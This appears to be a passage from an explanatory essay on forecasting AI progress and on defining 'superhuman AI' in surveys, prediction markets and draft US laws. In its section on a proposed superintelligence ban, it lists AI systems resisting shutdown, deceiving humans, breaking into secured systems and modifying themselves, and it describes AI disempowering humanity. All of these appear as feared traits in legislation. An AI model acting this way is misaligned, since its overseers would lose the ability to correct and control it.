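In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the systems on a benchmark of questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions.

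In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly that the people in the comparison worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It added that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had given forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies the market will look like an excellent forecaster without adding any information. Both objections are fair, though the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

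Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done better than the price they were given, after allowing for the lucky winners that testing so many would produce. The superforecasters' median forecast came close but didn't beat the price either. This is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, since it suggests that on these questions the market had already used most of the public information.

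On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner was a bot Jeffrey Liang of Texas built in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The bot beat hundreds of entrants, including bots from four well-funded companies. The article notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only four months.

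The reference class matters here too. In that spring's cup, a simpler bot run by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130, which puts it in the top 3%. But most of the people it beat had hardly taken part. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Another developer, from Preseen, reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This doesn't prove there is room to beat the market price, because a gambler with no skill who repeatedly bet everything at fair odds would have about one chance in 55,000 of doing the same. If a million people tried it, about 18 would succeed, and millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The developer may well be skilful, but a steady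 profit over thousands of separate bets would be much better evidence.

By November, AI equaled or beat the best people on standard questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The article expresses much less confidence about AI's performance on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. Nobody has yet been able to test AI on forecasts decades ahead.

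The prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. AI should catch up with the best teams in either case, then stop improving if both people and machines are close to the limit, or keep improving if the limit is much higher. The results from late 2026 are consistent with both possibilities, because the bots had only just caught up.

### When errors double

Some limits on forecasting would remain even for a machine that had read everything. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences grow until they change the whole outcome. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 10°C. If e is today's measurement error, the forecast lasts for

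n = log₂(10/e) days

A forecast that starts with an error of 0.01°C lasts about ten days. If a superhuman AI designed instruments a thousand times better, the error would start at 0.00001°C and the forecast would last about 20 days, because the error doubles daily and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A millionfold improvement would add about 20 days to the original ten. A forecast for a particular day next year would require a starting error with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point.

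Small errors grow faster than large ones in the real atmosphere, which limits how much forecasts can improve. According to Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

Intelligence is still useful in a chaotic world. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, because averages are much steadier than daily weather. A farmer who can't predict a hailstorm can put up nets to protect the crops. Yudkowsky's point about surprising strategies is strongest here, since an agent that can't foresee an event may still be able to make it harmless.

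Nobody knows how closely politics resembles the weather. If a small scandal can decide an election, and a chance meeting can start the scandal, forecasts made a year ahead may already be nearly as good as they can be. But nobody has measured how quickly errors in political forecasts double, or whether they double at a steady rate, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are near the limit is a reasonable guess.

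### Problems too big to search

Other limits come from the amount of computing a problem requires. The delivery driver with eight stops had 40,320 orders to choose from. With 30 stops, there would be about 2.7 × 10³². A computer that checked a billion billion orders every second would need about eight million years to find the shortest route by trying them all.

A cleverer method works out the best routes through small groups of stops and builds longer ones from these, instead of trying every route. This takes about 30² × 2³⁰ steps, or roughly a trillion. The same computer would finish in about a millionth of a second, so intelligence helps far more here than a faster machine would.

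But even this method needs about twice as many steps for each additional stop, so with 150 stops the same computer would take far longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists have long suspected that the steps grow in this way for every method that is guaranteed to find the shortest route. Other methods solve many large cases exactly in practice, and a driver is usually happy with a route within a few per cent of the best.

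Hardness of this kind limits machines as well as people, but it doesn't mean people are near the limit. No engine can search all of chess, yet engines beat every grandmaster. To argue that "superhuman" means little in some domain, a sceptic would need to show that people already do about as well as any practical method could.

A suspected limit can also turn out to be wrong. Much of the world's encryption depends on the assumption that certain problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, are too hard to solve. In December 2026, TheZvi reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and that they and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption methods. TheZvi didn't know what had prompted this. It would be unwise to name codebreaking as something superhuman AI could never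 do.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses an idea from economics to think about such limits. A farm that hires more workers produces more food, but each new worker adds less once all the land is in use. He suggests asking how much more a cleverer mind would achieve at a given task, and what else limits it. The other constraints he lists include the slowness of the outside world, missing data, chaos, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

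Greater skill at designing experiments can bring enormous returns, but only up to a point. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. A researcher who tests the compounds one at a time will need about 43 years on average. A better researcher notices that she can test several compounds in the same dish, provided they don't interfere with one another. She tests half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on, and finishes in ten months.

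A still better researcher numbers the compounds in binary and prepares ten dishes at once. The first dish contains every compound whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second every compound whose number has a 1 as its second digit, and so on. The bacteria die only in the dishes that contain the right compound, so the results give every digit of its number. The whole project takes one month.

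No researcher, human or machine, can do it with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests if all the compounds start out equally likely, because nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results. If each test takes a month, no one can finish in less than a month. More intelligence would help only by changing the problem, perhaps by predicting from chemistry which compounds are worth testing, or by inventing a test that takes a day. Amodei expects much of this and thinks powerful AI will gradually find ways around many of the obstacles, but not around the laws of physics.

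Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful, because much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations. A central bank can't experiment on copies of its economy. Drug trials can harm patients, and economic experiments can put people out of work, so societies restrict both.

Simulation may be one way around this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI can predict the effects of decisions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like, change one decision and see what difference it makes. How much an AI could learn this way about a real economy depends on how closely the game resembles one, and people can find that out only by waiting to see what the real economy does.

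## Can people forecast a system they have not defined?

Governments and companies want to know when machines will surpass human performance, and forecasters give them dates. Without a shared definition, forecasters may give the same date while predicting different events, or disagree about when a single event will happen. Surveys of AI researchers show how large this effect can be.

### Tasks by 2047, jobs by 2116

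Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

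A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The standard of comparison can't explain this gap, because both definitions require machines to be better and cheaper than human workers, make an exception for roles like jury service where being human is an advantage, and concern feasibility rather than adoption.

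Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job.

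The order of the questions may also matter. Before respondents estimated a date for all occupations, they estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. Thinking about difficult cases may have made the milestone seem further away.

If respondents confused feasibility with adoption, they were forecasting different events, and clearer wording would close the gap. If thinking about particular jobs changed their minds, they were forecasting the same event but hadn't thought it through, and a better definition wouldn't help much. AI Impacts could test this by asking a new group about several difficult tasks before asking about all tasks.

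AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the forecast for all occupations to 2098, so the gap was still 56 years.

At about the same time, 421 people, recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media of the AI website AI Digest, answered a question with the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected it by 2030. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. The two groups' forecasts differed by about 12 years on the same definition, whereas the AI Impacts researchers' forecasts differed by 56 years between two definitions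 that ought to give nearly the same date.

### Unstable answers to the same question

The way a question is asked can also change the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents received a list of years and gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by each one. The other half received a list of probabilities and gave the year for each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

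The same effect appears for definite milestones such as automating the job of a retail salesperson, so an unclear definition can't be the whole cause. People's guesses about the distant future seem unstable even when they know what they are guessing about.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops readers from choosing whichever date they prefer, and he found some evidence that they do this. Of seven papers that cited either date from the survey, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. But the 2073 estimate is useful only if the respondents were thinking of the same event. He accepts in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined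 or unstable".

Earlier surveys used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence", or the similar "human-level machine intelligence", for easier milestones. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom required a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A graph combining dates from these surveys would therefore mix changes of opinion with changes of definition.

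Specialists can confuse the definitions too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but gives Müller and Bostrom's definition instead of the one AI Impacts used. The substitution makes the gap look much less strange, since we would expect machines to master "most" professions well before all of them.

### What has to happen on Metaculus

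Forecasting websites try to avoid these problems with resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether a prediction has come true. One of the best-known examples is a question that Metaculus opened in 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

Metaculus requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person. It must score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

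A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to remember last week's conversation or learn an office job, so it might not be "general" in the sense the title would suggest to most people. A far more capable AI could also fail. Even if it learned unfamiliar games faster than any person, it wouldn't qualify until someone tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model that has read most of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, which would disqualify it, but outsiders can't check because companies rarely publish their training data.

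Comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* show that one person on the play-money prediction site bet against it because of the requirements for *Montezuma's Revenge* and a unified system. The bet depended on the question's exact criteria at least as much as on AI.

Metaculus's rules also allow for judgment. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that a system could meet the criteria can be enough without a demonstration. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first described the system in public, which may be long before the vote, so the milestone could already have passed unnoticed.

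Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general AI system". According to Manifold's copy of the question, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as a machine. It must also do well on exam questions and programming problems, and be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car. An AI that proved famous theorems but couldn't control a robot would fail. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the opposite worry, that a rigid system unable to develop new abilities might pass. Traders put the chance of this kind of false alarm at 76%, but there were too few of them for the number to mean much.

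The Forecasting Research Institute instead lets a panel decide whether AGI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its experts estimated when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
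| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes the four tests | 23 August 2028 |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | One "general" system passes the harder tests | October 2032 |

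A news report could describe any of these as the date when AI will match or surpass people.

Panel forecasts are easy to misreport. The institute once asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report presented this as the probability of rapid progress until a critic objected. The share and the probability can be very different. The average would be 23% if every expert were certain that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose "rapid", in which case they would all expect the majority to reject it. It would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance that all 100 would choose it and a 77% chance that none would.

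### Superintelligence before general AI

Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI has moved later while AI has improved. In February 2025, the median was 21 October 2027, and by July 2026 it was ten months later. Forecasters may have decided that the remaining abilities were harder than they had thought, or that nobody was going to run the required tests, but we can't tell which from the date alone.

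The February 2025 figures also conflict with each other. Metaculus asked how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI would appear, and the median answer was 42.2 months. Adding this to October 2027, the forecast date for weakly general AI, gives April 2031. But the median date for the first "general AI system" was July 2032, which would put superintelligence 15 months before general AI, even though a superintelligent AI would already be a general one on any usual definition.

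It may be that no forecaster believed this, because different people answered each question and adding two medians doesn't usually give the median of the total. But someone who took both dates from the same page would have a timeline that makes no sense. The superintelligence forecast is also measured from the arrival of weakly general AI, so a dispute over *Montezuma's Revenge* could move its date by years.

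### Marking Kurzweil

In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions about 2019. When the year came, 34 volunteers marked them, and most of the volunteers marked all 105. On average, they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about 10%, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

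Some of the wording in Kurzweil's predictions was hard to mark. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, one reader couldn't tell what Kurzweil meant by saying that employees' own learning was complicating an "issue" about employment. A commenter also points out that a charitable marker will call a vague prediction basically true when a stricter marker won't.

Markers also disagreed about predictions with several parts. One gave Kurzweil 10–20% on a set of predictions for which another had given him over 50%, mainly because the first required every part to be right. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, a marker who scores the parts separately will give 80% on average, while one who requires all four will call the prediction true only 41% of the time.

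But Kurzweil's predictions were more often wrong than vague. The volunteers were undecided about only a tenth of their judgments and called more than half of the predictions plainly false. One clear but wrong prediction was that by 2019 a convincing artificial sense of touch covering the whole body would be widely available.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu reviewed the records of several well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%. Most of Jacque Fresco's predictions were too far in the future to judge. John Naisbitt's were too vague to score, but Luu thought he had probably been better about the big picture than most of the others. Vague forecasts can therefore be roughly right, but readers can't reliably measure their accuracy.

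Short-range forecasts do better. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its predictions. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. These forecasters graded their own predictions and had to look only one year ahead, compared with Kurzweil's 20.

### Is AI 2027 on schedule?

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded the predictions for 2025 early the next year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual speed of progress with the speed in the scenario, so a score of 100% would mean that events were on schedule. The overall score was about 65%.

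The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, later than the predicted date of June.

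The total depends on how the group combines these results. It averaged them by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in all, wouldn't dominate. Those seven were mostly on schedule, and counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. The score for METR's time horizons depends on what counts as the prediction. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

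The worst problem was measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Progress on this measure scored only 17%, but that score means little because the starting point is uncertain. One of the graders said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the group had changed its mind about the starting point. AI Futures Project concedes that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high and wishes it had better data.

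The group judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule too, but some were hard to get wrong. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. One reader commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

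The scenario's most important prediction is that AI will go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of 2027 was about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months of progress takes 32 months, so the group moved the start of this transition to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group estimated that the transition would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

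This calculation assumes that a delay in revenue and test scores implies a similar delay in superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence with a stated margin over people, but none of the graded predictions tested for it. The 2025 results are evidence that the group can predict measurable trends fairly well, but much weaker evidence about whether those trends lead to the outcome the scenario describes.

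### Predicting a score

The AI Digest survey asked 421 participants to predict what the best AI scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
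| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are good, except the one for Cybench. Other experts have done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

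People can correctly predict a system's benchmark score without predicting what it will be able to do. The forecasters correctly expected AI to surpass human experts on RE-Bench. But Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate that research.

The same people were less accurate on questions about effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Nobody could score their forecast about persuasion, because OpenAI removed the category from its risk framework during the year.

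People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later, so the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts also didn't show who was right about the timing. Some forecasters expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much, so two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree by decades about when machines will do everything.

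Averages across ordinary work may be more informative. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was gradual and broad, which makes it easier to extrapolate. If the trend continues, AI will do most such tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But this forecast doesn't specify which tasks AI will still fail, and doing a task acceptably is far short of doing it better than the best people.

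Naming a particular ability can change a forecast considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Their estimate rose to 18% when they were told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. A reader who knows both estimates can see how much the forecast depends on that ability, and can revise the forecast when someone tests AI for it.

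### What a bad forecast shows

Bad forecasts about "superhuman AI" don't show that the term has no definite meaning, because people also make bad forecasts about well-defined events. Seismologists can define a magnitude 7 earthquake exactly but can't say when the next one will strike Tokyo.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that within 27 years AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. That milestone is much clearer than "every task". Three years later, Alpöge released his computer-checked proof of the hypothesis. If a proof produced with an expert's guidance counts, which is debatable, the forecast was wrong by more than two decades, and confusion about what a proof is doesn't explain the error.

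There is also some evidence that vague milestones share a meaning. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the forecast date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Both moved earlier again in the next edition. Respondents disagreed enormously about dates, but the same news apparently made both milestones seem closer, as we would expect if the two wordings referred to roughly the same thing.

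A precise date is poor evidence that a concept is clear. Metaculus reports its median forecast as an exact day because its software calculates the median from whatever people enter. If half the forecasters were imagining a good chatbot and the other half a machine that could run a company, the site would still display a single day.

Asking about the present is a better test because it requires no prediction. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews defined AGI for 103 AI researchers as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. The poll defined superintelligence as considerably exceeding the best human experts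 across a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% thought it already existed.

The poll was small, and some respondents may have known more than others about the latest systems. Researchers could remove that difference by giving everyone written descriptions of ten imaginary systems and asking which were superintelligent. If people agreed about all ten but gave dates 50 years apart, their disagreement would be about the future. Otherwise, they would need a better definition before anyone could interpret their dates.

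## How laws and contracts define superhuman AI

Drafting a law or contract about "superhuman AI" is a practical test of whether anyone can specify the term. The drafter has to define what the rule covers before such an AI exists, and other people may go to prison or lose billions of dollars over the wording, whereas vagueness in a forecast only makes it less accurate.

Drafters have tried giving existing AI a new name, comparing a system with humans, using a substitute measure that is easier to test, and basing the definition on a sum of money or the judgment of a panel of experts. A good rule should let two honest parties who know the same facts agree on whether a system meets the definition. Timing also matters, because a ban on building a dangerous system is of little use if nobody can apply it until the system has been built.

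### A new name for everything

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that aren't statutes. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide, *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that the order changes no statute, imposes no duties on private companies and carries no penalties.

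For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives the definition, which comes from an existing statute on AI research. It covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that recommend films both fit this definition. Two honest parties could usually agree on what it covers, but it sets no threshold between Super Intelligence and ordinary AI, because the order renamed everything that already counted as AI.

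Trump's stated reason for the new name was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The order gives another reason, quoted in *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* (Goel, 2026), which is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of these technologies. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, adds that they let Americans "achieve what was previously impossible", but a spam filter can qualify as "Super Intelligence" without doing anything previously impossible.

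The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to send him a proposed statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". According to Yeni Safak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, the definition is supposed to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". It would be hard to write a stable law that did this. If the term covered only systems at the frontier, a model could stop qualifying within months because a competitor had released a better one.

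The 60 days ended on 28 November. The White House doesn't appear to have published a proposal by then, and Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't specify whether it must publish one. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and a change could affect every law that relies on it. Wiley expect the review to reach laws on research funding and technical standards. A definition limited to very powerful systems might accidentally exclude ordinary machine-learning research from a funding programme.

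In late November, Trump complained that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial intelligence". He announced that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory", meaning "super intelligence". The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), it could issue guidance or question companies that used another word in their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with an analysis of its costs, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. Neither the SEC nor the White House gave details. Trump didn't specify who would have to use the term, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

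Such a rule would make company reports less informative. A shareholder who read that a firm had spent $50 million on super intelligence couldn't tell whether it had bought better spam filters or was trying to build a machine that could outperform every person at every task.

### "Match", "exceed" and "most"

On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban it. They used the word in a sense much closer to Bostrom's, and had to write that sense into criminal law.

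The campaign for a ban began with a much looser text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published in October 2025. Its preamble describes superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban*, signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

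This standard is demanding because a machine that lost to one person at a few ordinary tasks might not meet it. But the statement doesn't quantify "significantly", "essentially" or its two conditions for lifting the ban. Signers could disagree, for example, about whether 80% of scientists would be a consensus. That is acceptable in a petition, which is meant to show that many people want a law, but a court would need more precise terms.

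The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have described their definition in more than one way. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The version quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains".

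The two versions would ban different machines. Suppose a system is better than people in 30 of 100 domains, equal to them in 30 and worse in 40. The first version would cover it because it matches or exceeds people in 60 domains, which is surely a broad range, but the second would not because it exceeds them in only 30. Under the first version, a machine that merely equalled people across a broad range would count as a superintelligence, although most writers would call it an AGI at most.

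Neither version specifies which humans the AI is compared with. Whether an AI leads in "most domains" also depends on how someone divides them. If an AI leads in six of ten domains, a defence lawyer could split one of the other four into four smaller ones, and the AI would lead in only six of 13.

These gaps matter more in criminal law than in a petition. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. This bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

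The definition's second branch covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. It avoids comparing abilities and directly describes what the sponsors fear. Honest parties would certainly agree that a system met this definition once it had overthrown the government. Before then, they could test only parts of the ability, such as hacking or persuasion, and could disagree about whether those parts amounted to the whole.

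Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* a year before Trump signed his order. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, its definition of artificial superintelligence includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The autonomy requirement excludes a program that excels at exams but does nothing until someone asks it a question, though the performance requirement still leaves open which humans the system must surpass and by how much.

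### Banning the warning signs

Sanders and Casar's bill relies partly on the comparison with humans, but it also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

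Summaries of the list in that article, in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) together describe six traits. Each trait, as summarized, is open to dispute.

| Trait | What honest parties could dispute |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | How much faster is "greatly"? |
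| Getting into secured systems without permission | How secure? A simple program can guess a weak password |
| Continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down | Does server software that restarts itself after a failure count? |
| Providing "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Uplift for whom? A textbook helps a beginner |
| Deceiving humans | Does a poker program that bluffs count? |
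| Modifying its own functions | Does every program that learns from its users count? |

Most of these traits are much easier to test than "exceeds human performance across most domains". For example, a tester can check whether a model is able to break into a secured computer. The traits are banned because they can appear long before a system surpasses people at everything.

The disadvantage is that the ban may already cover systems in use. Reason quotes the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is right, the leading AI companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. The article also cites a November estimate from METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its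 research. People could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating the work, but the bill also covers a system that can "automate" it.

Casar might accept much of this. He wants to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Since the midterm elections, he has said that a short bill against it should be a priority in the new Congress. But the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. The idea of a precursor has also confused professional readers. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives three of the traits as the bill's definition of superintelligence. By that definition, any system that could break into a secured computer would be a superintelligence.

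Developers would have trouble knowing in advance whether they would break the law. A company usually learns what a model can do by training and testing it, and by then it has already developed and possessed the model. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so the company would need to predict the result. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted most scores for 2025 well but badly underestimated the result on the hacking benchmark. A company that made the same mistake about a banned ability could face these penalties.

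Roll Call reports that under the bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review companies' plans before development and approve systems before release, with advice from a scientific board. Officials could then settle doubtful cases one at a time. Companies would get an answer earlier, but it would depend on the officials' judgment at least as much as on the definition.

The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won majorities in the November elections, but Trump, who has said he will encourage the technology, remains president.

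### Counting operations

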